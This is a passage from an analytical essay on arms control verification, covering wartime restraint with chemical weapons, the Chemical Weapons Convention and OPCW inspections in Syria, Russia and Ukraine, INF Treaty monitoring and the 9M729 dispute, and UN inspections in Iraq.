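| Japan against the United States, 1941–45 | Yes | Neither used gas |
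| Germany against Britain and the Soviet Union, 1939–45 | Yes | No side used gas in battle, apart from isolated incidents |
| Iraq against Iran, 1983–88 | Hardly | Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents |

All the main armies had gas in 1939–45 and several were at times desperate, so their restraint in Europe needs explaining. Fear of retaliation is well documented. Germany was deterred partly by the prospect of Allied nerve agents, which did not exist. It had made about 12,000 tonnes of the nerve agent tabun, but in 1943 Otto Ambros, a chemist and industrialist, told Hitler that the Allies could probably make it too. By then Allied bombers could reach German cities far more easily than German bombers could reach British ones.

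Gas was also an awkward weapon. It contaminates ground that an attacker wants to cross, and forces the attacker's own troops into masks and heavy clothing. These drawbacks gave Germany a good reason not to use gas while advancing in 1940, and gave the Allies the same reason in 1944. They explain less about why defending armies held back. In 1940, for example, British commanders planned to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed in England.

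Unreadiness is a weak explanation for the same reason. Britain began the war with small stocks, and each side overestimated the other's, but by 1944 both had plenty. That July, Churchill asked his military chiefs to study a gas attack on German cities and dismissed moral objections as absurd. They advised against it, largely because Germany would retaliate and gas would hamper the campaign in France.

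Moral aversion mattered more in Washington, where President Roosevelt disliked gas and publicly ruled out using it first. Aversion cannot explain why the German government, which was murdering prisoners with gas in its camps, did not use gas on the battlefield. It may still have contributed indirectly, by making officers reluctant between the wars to prepare for gas warfare.

In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro raised a harder problem for the view that fear of retaliation prevented gas warfare. Britain and Germany had also hoped to avoid bombing cities and sinking merchant ships without warning, and both could retaliate, yet restraint broke down. Legro's explanation is that air forces and submarine services had planned around such attacks, while no important branch of either military had planned around gas. The economist Thomas Schelling had earlier noted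 that both sides can recognise "no gas" as a limit without talking, whereas bombing can spread by accident from docks to nearby houses.

These explanations are compatible. Fear of retaliation restrained governments more reliably where the line was clear and their generals were not pressing them to cross it. The Japanese case is good evidence that the fear itself mattered, since the same army, with the same training and doctrine, used gas on the Chinese but not on the Americans. Roosevelt had explicitly threatened to retaliate. The comparison has one flaw, which Richard Price examined in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). Governments had often presented the ban as a rule among "civilised" nations, so an opponent that could not retaliate was sometimes also one the attacker held in contempt.

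When the victim of a gas attack could not retaliate in kind, other states rarely punished the attacker for using gas. Italy used gas against Ethiopia although both had joined the Protocol. The League of Nations had already imposed sanctions on Italy for the invasion, but these excluded oil, and the League lifted them in July 1936 after Ethiopia's defeat. In March 1984 United Nations investigators found evidence of mustard gas and tabun in the parts of Iran they inspected, but they did not name Iraqi forces as the user until March 1986. Several governments tightened export controls on the ingredients, but the Security Council imposed no sanctions, and Iraq kept using gas until the war ended in 1988.

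### Morrow's evidence on reciprocity

The political scientist James Morrow looked for reciprocity across the laws of war, because a handful of cases can mislead. He and Hyeran Jo assembled data on wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. They graded how well each side obeyed the rules towards each opponent, on a four-step scale from full compliance to none. They graded gas separately from other subjects such as prisoners, bombing and the treatment of civilians.

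In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), Morrow found that one side's conduct closely tracked its opponent's, especially if both had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies that had ratified behaved better than those that had not, but other governments showed no such difference. Compliance was among the best on chemical and biological weapons and worst on the treatment of civilians.

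Morrow explains these differences by who is able to break a rule. A frightened soldier can shoot a prisoner against orders, and the other side cannot easily tell that crime from a policy. But a gas attack needs stocks, specialists and permission from superiors, so the victim can fairly treat it as a government's decision, and the government can stop it if it chooses.

Two features of the data weaken the case for reciprocity. Opponents may behave alike because the war is bitter, rather than because they are responding to each other. Many of the states also had little or no gas, so part of the good record may reflect a lack of means. Downs and his colleagues identified the same problem in compliance records generally. Still, Morrow's results agree with the cases in the table, and they suggest that treaties can help even without inspectors, by settling in advance what will count as a violation.

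### Giving up the means of reply

Deterring gas attacks by threatening to retaliate with gas has a serious drawback, because every state must keep gas to prevent its use. States can also use stocks kept for retaliation to start a gas war at a day's notice, and such stocks did not protect Ethiopia or Iran from gas attacks. By the late 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union together held nearly 70,000 tonnes of gas. Negotiators had already put germ weapons in a separate treaty. In 1991 the United States stopped insisting on a right to retaliate with gas. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, and it entered into force in 1997.

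The convention allows no reservations, and a member that suffers a gas attack may not retaliate with gas. Members therefore have to rely on other kinds of punishment and on early warning from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an inspectorate in The Hague. The convention has 193 members. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed it, and Israel has signed but not ratified it.

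New members must declare any weapons, the factories that made them, and civilian plants that work with chemicals of concern. Any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use and holds a type and quantity that fit that use. Inspectors use lists called schedules to decide where to look first. Schedule 1 covers agents such as sarin, and a state may keep no more than a tonne of these for research, medicine and protection. The other schedules cover chemicals with larger civilian markets.

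| Site | Example | Notice | Normal maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 plant | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 plant | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a gas in 1915–18 | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemical plant | A plant that could switch products | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Challenge inspection | Any site, declared or not | 12 hours | 84 hours |

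Chemical companies took part in the negotiations and in trial inspections, and the rules reflect their worries about trade secrets. Inspectors may ask only for what they need to check a declaration. Plant managers can cover control panels and hide formulas. Inspectors can set their analytical instruments to recognise only listed chemicals, so a test shows whether a banned substance is present without revealing what else is in the sample. These limits are practical because Vaynman and Volpe's table classes chemical technology as a case where inspectors need close access but learn little about the rest of the armed forces.

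Routine visits are too few to catch a careful violator. A state does not have to accept more than 20 a year to its Schedule 3 plants and other organic chemical plants combined. In a country with 1,000 of these plants, each has about a 2% chance of a visit in a given year, and a secret plant would not be on the list of sites to inspect.

The drafters meant challenge inspections to fill that gap. Any member can demand one anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can block a request only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. However, the accused state can restrict access to parts of a site, and it can keep inspectors outside the perimeter for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. Together with the 12 hours' notice, that gives it up to five days, enough time to remove a good deal from a small laboratory.

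No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that requests one makes a public accusation, may have to reveal its intelligence, and gives its rival a victory if the inspectors find nothing. It may also prompt a challenge inspection of its own sites. Asking the rival privately is less risky. The possibility of a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, but after almost thirty years without one, a potential violator has reason to doubt that anyone will request one.

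The convention's clearest success is the destruction of declared stocks. Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes, of which Russia held about 40,000 and the United States almost 28,000. Russia finished destroying its stock in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. OPCW inspectors watched throughout. The convention was not the only cause, since in 1985 the US Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the old American stock. But Congress was then also paying for a new type of gas weapon to replace it, which the convention ruled out.

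### Syria

The total covers only what states declared. Syria joined in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. It joined under American and Russian pressure and to avoid airstrikes, according to Arab News's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Ships carried about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals out of the country in 2014, and other states destroyed them. Inspectors also confirmed the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared.

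They soon doubted the declaration, and over the years they recorded 26 discrepancies. Of these, 19 were still unresolved in May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Several involved potentially large quantities of undeclared agents and munitions. Meanwhile, Syrian forces attacked towns with chlorine, which any state may lawfully hold for treating water, and in 2017 also with sarin. A hidden remnant of this size was deadly to civilians without masks, though it would have been of little use against a modern army.

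In Syria, investigators could establish that gas had been used before they had the authority to say who used it. A joint body of the United Nations and the OPCW named perpetrators from 2015 until late 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal. In June 2018 the convention's members voted to give the OPCW its own team to identify perpetrators. That team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. The OPCW's Executive Council then gave Syria 90 days to declare what it had hidden, but Syria did none of what the council asked.

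Detection led to limited penalties. American missiles struck an airbase after the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and the United States, Britain and France bombed suspected chemical sites after an attack on Douma a year later. In 2021 the treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights, a step that Al-Monitor (2026) describes as unprecedented. These penalties did not make the government give up its remaining weapons. Only the threat of force in 2013 had made Syria give up large quantities of chemical weapons, and even then it handed over only what it chose to declare.

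Inspectors gained real access after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new authorities handed over dozens of boxes of documents and let inspectors interview former weapons scientists. The OPCW had information on more than 100 suspected locations beyond the 26 the old government had declared, and by May 2026 its teams had visited over 20. That month they found undeclared munitions at several sites. Syrian officials counted more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, along with ingredients for sarin, according to The National (2026). Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (Global Issues, 2026).

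In June Syria declared another production facility and a chemical used to make nerve agents. The Executive Council restored Syria's rights in July. The 2021 decision had required a full accounting first, but in November 2025 the members authorised the council to act on partial progress. In August inspectors watched the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under their supervision since 2014, as the disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu told the Security Council (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026).

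The work of finding and destroying Syria's chemical weapons is unfinished. Early in November, inspectors identified what they believe is more equipment for making or using them, according to Ibrahim's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026). On 26 November, Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile, according to Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (2026). OPCW inspectors also learned that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and fighting in the region forced them to leave the country for several weeks in the spring. Syria's representative told the Security Council that Israeli attacks had at times halted the search completely.

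### The Novichok poisonings

In March 2018, just over five months after Russia finished destroying its declared stock, someone smeared a nerve agent on the door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in the English city of Salisbury. The agent belonged to a group known as Novichok, developed in the Soviet Union. Skripal and his daughter survived. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent.

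OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, but the organisation did not say who had used it. British investigators traced the attack to officers of Russian military intelligence, and a public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorised it. Russia has always denied responsibility. Britain and its allies expelled about 150 Russian diplomats, and the United States added sanctions. In 2019 the convention's members, including Russia, agreed to add the Novichok agents to Schedule 1.

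These responses did not prevent another poisoning. In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight from Siberia, and German and OPCW laboratories found a Novichok agent in samples taken from him. The European Union and Britain sanctioned six officials and a research institute. The following year 45 governments put formal questions to Russia under the convention, and Russia replied with questions of its own. None of the 45 governments asked for a challenge inspection.

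The poisonings show that a ban on possession cannot reliably prevent murder, and that laboratories can identify the weapon while governments still disagree about the culprit. They do not show that Russia kept a militarily useful arsenal, because an assassin needs only a tiny amount of nerve agent. A small laboratory can make that much, and no audit of 40,000 tonnes could rule it out.

### Ukraine

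Most of the allegations from Ukraine concern CS, a tear gas. The convention lets police use it against crowds but forbids it as a method of warfare. Soldiers exposed to gas cannot tell whether it is lethal, and they may retaliate with something worse. Tear gas can also drive soldiers out of a trench into gunfire.

In May 2024 the OPCW considered the accusations from both sides "insufficiently substantiated", according to the Kyiv Independent's report *Watchdog*. The evidence has since become much stronger. That November, the OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories had separately found CS gas in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench. Its February 2025 report confirmed CS in three more incidents. The OPCW had no mandate on either visit behind these reports to establish who had used the gas, as the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* also notes.

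Ukraine asked in July 2025 for a body that could name those responsible. It investigated the first incident itself, with OPCW help, and in November 2026 published a 79-page report blaming Russian troops. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the OPCW judged Ukraine's handling of the evidence to have met its standards. Russia's envoy replied that the report relied on a fabricated social media post.

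Ukraine has counted more than 14,000 incidents, the Ukrainian agency UNN (2026) reported in November. The count is Ukraine's own, and the OPCW has examined only a few of the cases. The Moscow Times (2024) reported that Britain and the United States also accuse Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Russia makes the same charge against Ukraine, citing attacks in January and April 2026, according to Maxim Aleshin (2026) of the Russian broadcaster Vesti. In its published findings from visits to Ukraine, the OPCW has confirmed CS but not chloropicrin.

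Russia has so far faced modest additional consequences for being caught. More than 30 countries demanded in November 2026 that it stop, as Fenbert reported in *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons* (2026). The same week, Russia failed to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council for the fourth time in a row, losing to Poland and Estonia, according to UNN. A government already fighting a major war under heavy sanctions has little reason to fear such demands or exclusion from the council. Ukraine could respond with tear gas of its own, but it depends on foreign governments that support the ban and would risk losing their help for a small advantage in the trenches.

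## Missiles in Europe and Iraq's weapons: inspections accepted and refused

In the early 1980s the United States demanded the right to inspect almost any site related to Soviet missiles at any time, which was even broader than a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons convention. It later decided that it could not safely give Soviet inspectors the same access. The two governments settled on narrower inspections, and in 1987 they banned a whole class of missiles.

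The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. It did not cover missiles on ships or aircraft.

### Missiles on trucks

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach most of Western Europe. NATO agreed in 1979 to accept new American missiles in Europe while supporting talks to limit both sides' weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). Both sides' missiles could reach their targets within minutes, which gave each side some reason to fire first in a crisis.

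President Reagan proposed in November 1981 that both sides give up such missiles altogether. Richard Perle, a Pentagon official, had urged him to do so. George Perkovich, in *No Losers*, suggests that one motive was to get money for new weapons, since Congress was more willing to fund them if the administration appeared to be pursuing arms control. Six years later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, surprised many people by accepting.

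Satellites had been enough to verify earlier agreements because those covered missiles in fixed silos. The SS-20 travelled on a truck, which its crew could move at night and hide under a roof. Analysts looking at a photograph of an empty base could not tell whether the army had destroyed the missiles or driven them away.

### Why Washington dropped "anytime, anywhere"

In the first round of talks, which broke down in 1983, American negotiators asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere". Soviet officials refused because they expected the inspectors to study weapons that the treaty would permit. The Americans had not had to think hard about hosting such inspections themselves. Coe and Vaynman document in their online appendix that American officials sometimes proposed inspections during the Cold War that they would not have accepted, because they were confident that the Soviets would refuse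 and be blamed.

Once agreement looked possible, officials in Washington worked out what Soviet inspectors could demand to see. The list included stealth technology, advanced radar and the industrial processes of private contractors. Officials nicknamed the plan "Fruit Loops" because it would have let a Soviet team ask to inspect a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA advised against any on-site inspections. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the talks could have failed over the trade-off between detecting Soviet cheating and protecting American secrets.

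Soviet leaders, by contrast, were becoming more willing to accept inspections. In the summer of 1986 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, began telling the generals that the inspections the Americans wanted were harmless enough. At a Politburo meeting on conventional forces that August, the chief of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that inspectors would discover how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions were and "see all that shame". The politicians overruled him. By 1987 Soviet negotiators were offering to let Americans inside missile factories, which was more access than the US government wanted, although some of these offers were probably bluffs.

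Coe and Vaynman conclude that the trade-off between transparency and security had become mild enough for a deal. Their evidence supports this, but the trade-off eased for different reasons on each side. The Americans made the inspections less revealing. The Soviet military still had much the same secrets as in 1983, but the leadership now valued them less, and a different leader might have refused to open the same factories. Gorbachev also stood to gain from inspections of Soviet sites, because they would give him more control over the arms industry.

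### A sensor at the factory gate

The hardest verification problem was at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow. The missile plant there had assembled the SS-20 and would keep assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty permitted. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railway wagons. One reliable difference was the second stage, which was 2.87 metres long in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long in the SS-25, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official history.

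Opening every canister would have exposed the SS-25's design, so the Americans measured that 20-centimetre difference from outside. In late 1983, just after the talks collapsed, the Pentagon had asked Sandia National Laboratories to study ways of monitoring factory gates, and Sandia built a full-scale test site. Up to 30 American inspectors lived beside the plant and watched its gate and perimeter day and night, but could not go in. They weighed and measured each wagon large enough to carry a banned missile. An X-ray machine called CargoScan then showed the size of the second stage through the canister wall.

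Inspectors could also choose eight missiles a year at random and have their canisters opened. If the plant shipped 80 missiles in a year and ten were illegal, eight random openings would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of the ten, even if someone had fooled the X-ray machine. In return, Soviet inspectors watched the gate of a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II.

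A similar problem arose at former SS-20 bases that the Soviet army had converted for the SS-25. Inspectors counted neutrons outside the canister, because the SS-20's three warheads give off a different pattern from the SS-25's one. They compared each reading with measurements taken at Soviet bases in 1989. If the two differed by more than 50%, the Soviet side had to open the canister, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. The inspectors could also choose one canister at each base and look inside it.

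CargoScan nearly caused a breakdown. In early 1990 Soviet officials objected to how the Americans stored the images and ran the machine, and on 1 March they refused to let a missile pass through it. The wagon carrying it sat in an American building under constant watch for eight days. On 9 March plant officials took it away, and two more left unscanned that day. The American commander used his right to have the first canister opened, and Secretary of State James Baker protested to Shevardnadze. Experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk revising the procedures, and the machine was working by the end of the month, as the Federation of American Scientists recounts. Both governments wanted the treaty to survive, so they treated the dispute as a technical problem.

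By the end of May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Each had carried out all 60 short-notice inspections the treaty allowed it in the first three years. The right to inspect ended on 31 May 2001, thirteen years after the treaty took effect, but the ban had no end date.

### The 9M729

A few years after the inspectors went home, Russia began work on a banned missile.

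| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | Russia probably begins secret development of the 9M729, a land-based cruise missile |
| 2008 | The United States notices activities that raise concern |
| Late 2011 | The Obama administration begins to tell members of Congress |
| 2013 | American officials raise the matter with Russia |
| July 2014 | The United States publicly accuses Russia of a violation |
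| 2015 | Russia has completed its flight tests |
| November 2016 | The treaty's Special Verification Commission meets and makes no progress |
| December 2016 | Russia apparently deploys the missile |
| Late 2017 | The United States publishes the missile's name, and Russia admits that it exists |
| 2 February 2019 | Both countries suspend the treaty |
| 2 August 2019 | The American withdrawal takes effect and the treaty ends |

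Russia disguised the tests by using an exception in the treaty, which let each side test a longer-range missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, from November 2018, describes the method. Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each kind of test could look lawful on its own, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

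Extending the inspections past 2001 would probably not have caught the 9M729. The Americans at Votkinsk watched a ballistic missile factory, but a different design bureau, Novator, developed the 9M729. Short-notice visits covered sites the two sides had declared. The treaty's inspectors were good at confirming that old missiles were gone and that one known factory was not making more, but they had no right to search elsewhere for a new missile. American intelligence found the 9M729 through its own monitoring.

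Russia had shown an interest in leaving the treaty well before the accusation. In 2005, its defence minister raised a possible withdrawal with his American counterpart, according to Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*. Russian officials complained that China and other neighbours were free to build missiles that Russia could not. Perkovich suggests that a state may consider cheating when the military balance has shifted against it since it signed a treaty, and that Russia may have seen the INF Treaty this way. An American compliance report, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*, cited Russia's earlier approaches about withdrawal as context for the violation.

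For years Russia denied having any such missile and demanded more information, which Coats took as an attempt to find out how the United States had detected it. After Washington published the missile's name, Russian officials described the 9M729 as an upgrade of a permitted missile and said that it had flown less than 480 kilometres at its maximum range. They also accused the United States of three violations, involving armed drones, target missiles for defence tests, and the Mk-41 launchers at an American missile-defence site in Romania.

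Russia's complaint about the Mk-41 launcher was the most substantial. Warships use the same type of launcher to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, which have a range far above 500 kilometres. The United States insisted that the launchers in Romania could not fire them. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, it test-fired a Tomahawk from a Mk-41 on land in California. The test made Russia's worry harder to dismiss, though it did not prove that the Romanian launchers had ever broken the treaty.

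In January 2019 Russian diplomats offered to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not reach the banned range, if the Americans would demonstrate that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. Washington rejected the offer and demanded that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and its supporting equipment. Russia then showed a canister to journalists and foreign military attachés. American and other NATO officials stayed away, arguing that seeing a missile's canister would not show how far the missile could fly.

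The Moscow Times opinion piece *Russia Denies It Violates the INF Treaty. OK, Show It* proposed a more useful exhibition, in which American experts would measure features that affect range, such as the fuel tanks, while Russia covered up the rest of the missile. The two countries had done something similar under New START, when Russian experts examined American B-1 bombers to confirm that they no longer had a nuclear role. Such an exhibition would have been easy to hold and would have tested Russia's account, but Russia could have brought a modified missile with a smaller tank. It also would not have explained the long flights from the fixed launcher, which Russia refused to answer questions about.

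In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine and that one of the missiles had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If they are right, the range of 480 kilometres that Russia had claimed was false.

### Did verification fail, or the response?

American intelligence noticed the programme about eight years before Russia deployed the missile, which is timely detection by any ordinary standard. The response was much slower, and until late 2017 it consisted mainly of meetings, reports and studies of military options. In December 2017, a year after the deployment, the Trump administration announced economic measures against companies involved and research on an American missile of the same range. The treaty allowed research, so even this step matched only a small part of what Russia had done.

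In 2017 the American defense secretary, James Mattis, judged that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". Modest penalties might therefore have deterred Russia if it had expected them.

It is harder to say which penalty would have worked. The obvious one was to leave the treaty, but Coats thought Russia probably wanted to be free of it while keeping the United States bound. Withdrawal deprived Russia only of the limits on the United States. The Americans also had no comparable missile ready to deploy on land, and no ally had publicly offered to host one. The United States already had similar missiles at sea and in the air, which reduced its need to match the 9M729 and made a threat to do so less believable.

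Egel and Vaynman argue that treaties should include penalties short of withdrawal for this reason. They add that a violation need not end cooperation. The Soviet Union broke an earlier missile agreement, SALT II, by developing the SS-25 and encrypting test data, but the United States still went on to negotiate the INF Treaty. Waiting eventually worked with the Krasnoyarsk radar because a new Soviet leadership wanted better relations. Russia's leaders in the 2010s did not, and another five years of meetings would probably have achieved nothing.

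Verification did fall short in persuading others. With no right to inspect after 2001, Washington had to rely on secret intelligence, and it did not publicly explain the trick with the two launchers until November 2018. NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the accusation a few days later, more than four years after the United States had made it. If Washington had made its case publicly sooner, its allies might have put pressure on Russia while it was still testing. President Trump cited the violation when he decided to withdraw, but he also cited China, which had never joined the treaty and was building large numbers of the missiles it banned.

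### After the treaty

In November 2024 Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at a factory in Ukraine. *The Oreshnik IRBM* (Lewis and Stein, 2024) described the strike as apparently the first combat use of an intermediate-range ballistic missile, although the missile flew less than its full range. In August 2025 Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by a promise not to deploy such missiles first, and it has since placed the Oreshnik in Belarus. Russia also moved some nuclear warheads there in May 2026, according to *The Bear With The Bomb* (Loss and Westgaard, 2026).

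NATO said in 2019 that it did not intend to put new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe, but its members have since become more interested in conventional ones. Germany agreed in July 2026 to buy Tomahawks from the United States (Bulleri, *Deutschland kauft Tomahawk-Marschflugkörper in den USA*, 2026). According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the American military flew a Mk 70 launcher to Norway around the end of August, making Norway the second European country to receive one. The Mk 70 is a land-based launcher related to the Mk-41. Russia's Foreign Ministry said its missiles could reach Moscow from Norway (Reuters, *Russia slams US dispatch of missile system to Norway*, 2026). A ministry spokeswoman told Sputnik that such steps would "nullify the prerequisites" for serious talks with Washington (*US Placing Missiles in Europe to Cancel Strategic Stability Talks Prerequisites*, 2026).

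The Norwegian military said the launcher had stayed for only a couple of hours, as part of an exercise in flying such a system in quickly, according to NTB's *Russland kritiserer utplassering av amerikansk missilsystem i Trøndelag*. That speed would complicate any new ban, because an inspection that found no launchers in Norway would reveal little about whether one was there the next day. The launcher also fits inside a shipping container, so it would be even harder to track than a truck-mounted SS-20.

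In November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But the next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal negotiations, according to Kommersant. Moskva 24's *FT* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that European governments may reopen talks with Moscow about not deploying missiles.

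### Iraq after the Gulf War

Iraq gave up its weapons but could not convince its enemies that it had. After a coalition drove its army out of Kuwait in 1991, the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes and its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres. Economic sanctions were to continue until it did. Unlike the parties to the INF Treaty, Iraq received no right to inspect anyone else.

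At first Iraq cheated, concealing parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one from the inspectors of the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM). The full extent emerged only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law fled to Jordan in August 1995 following a family quarrel. American officials learned from this that Iraq could hide a large programme for years and that they might discover it only by luck.

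The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, found that Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. It discovered no stockpiles, apart from some old chemical shells, and concluded that Saddam had hoped to restart the programmes once sanctions ended. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its hidden weapons in 1991 but kept poor records, so it could not account for all of them when it later said they were gone.

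By then inspectors had almost nothing left to find in Iraq, but Iraq was obstructing them. In late 1998 UNSCOM withdrew, and American and British aircraft bombed Iraq. No inspectors returned for nearly four years.

### What the inspectors would have seen

Coe and Vaynman, drawing largely on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Iraq obstructed inspections to protect Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him and supported Iraqis who were plotting to do so. The CIA had placed people in inspection teams and reportedly used the visits to coordinate with the plotters.

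The places that inspectors most needed to search were also those Saddam relied on for his safety. His palaces were numerous and large enough to hide weapons work, but inspecting them would have revealed where he slept and how his guards protected him. The Special Security Organisation, which ran his personal security, also had the job of concealing the weapons programmes, so inspectors had to question its staff and visit its offices.

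Two further pieces of evidence support this explanation. In captured recordings of private meetings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits Iraq blocked were to palaces, security offices or similar sites. If Iraq had been protecting hidden weapons, it would probably have obstructed more visits to laboratories, factories and military depots.

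American officials mostly read the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Their intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, but they had little direct evidence. This did not surprise them, because they believed Iraq was good at hiding things. Some analysts suggested that Saddam might instead be worried about his own safety, but this had little effect on policy.

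A calculation shows how much this suggestion should have mattered. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that Iraq possesses banned weapons, and a 90% chance that it will obstruct inspectors if it does. If she thinks an Iraq without such weapons would obstruct inspectors only 10% of the time, obstruction should raise her 50% estimate to 90%. But if she thinks it would do so 80% of the time, because inspections endanger its ruler, her estimate should rise only to about 53%.

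### Other explanations of Iraq's conduct

Many accounts hold that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons, and the Iraq Survey Group gave this motive great weight. Iraq had fought Iran for eight years, and its army was much weaker after 1991. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he refused inspectors. Other accounts suggest that he wanted to keep enemies inside Iraq afraid.

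Coe and Vaynman think these accounts misread the evidence, and the pattern of blocked visits supports them. A government that was bluffing would have made its greatest show of secrecy at places that looked like weapons plants. Iraq also repeatedly said it had no such weapons, which would have weakened a bluff, although Iran may not have believed it. Saddam's remark to the FBI fits both theories. If he feared that inspectors would expose his army's weakness to Iran, he was still worried about what openness would reveal, though to a different enemy.

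Some of Iraq's obstruction was meant to conceal things. Until 1995 it was hiding banned work, and later it may have wanted to protect documents and expertise for when sanctions ended. Fear for the regime explains the obstruction after 1995 better than the obstruction before it.

Iraq also had little to gain from full cooperation. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. The following year Congress made removing Saddam official American policy. If he expected sanctions and plots against him to continue whatever he did, letting inspectors into his palaces would have put him in danger and brought him nothing in return.

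This last point is a problem for Coe and Vaynman. They argue that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted any inspection, the United States would have been satisfied, and there would have been no war. They also reject the view that inspectors could never have proved that Iraq had no banned weapons, since the Iraq Survey Group did so at modest cost. But the Survey Group worked in an occupied country, with captured files and officials in custody, and no government would consent to those conditions.

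Events in the last months before the war also count against them. In November 2002, under threat of invasion, Iraq readmitted inspectors, who entered a presidential palace within about a week. They found missiles that exceeded the 150-kilometre limit, which Iraq began destroying, but no active chemical, biological or nuclear programme. The United States invaded in March 2003 anyway. One can reply that Iraq's cooperation was late, incomplete and easy to reverse once the troops went home. But better access alone probably would not have satisfied the US government, which also wanted Saddam gone.

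### When punishment does not depend on compliance

The earlier arithmetic assumed that a state which keeps a ban goes unpunished. Suppose instead that it has a chance f of suffering the penalty L anyway, because others wrongly believe it is cheating. Compliance is then worth −fL instead of zero, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from G/(G + L) to

p ≥ (G + fL)/(G + L)

With G and L both at 10, a 40% chance that a compliant state is punished raises the required chance of detection from 50% to 70%. If compliant states are punished as often as cheats, the penalty no longer gives anyone a reason to comply, so only certain detection is enough.

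Iraq was close to that position after 1996. Better inspections could have helped by lowering f, but only if Washington had been willing to act on a favourable result. The failure with Russia was different, because the Americans correctly identified its violation but then imposed little that it minded. Iraq suffered more even though the evidence against it was weak and the case against Russia was much stronger. The United States invaded Iraq, but it could not invade Russia, a nuclear power, and had few good ways to act on the evidence against it.

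## Nuclear tests: how small a violation can be detected

Early in 1963 the Soviet Union was willing to allow two or three foreign inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed with Britain that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and seismologists could not always tell the two apart without an inspection on site.

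### Three inspections or seven

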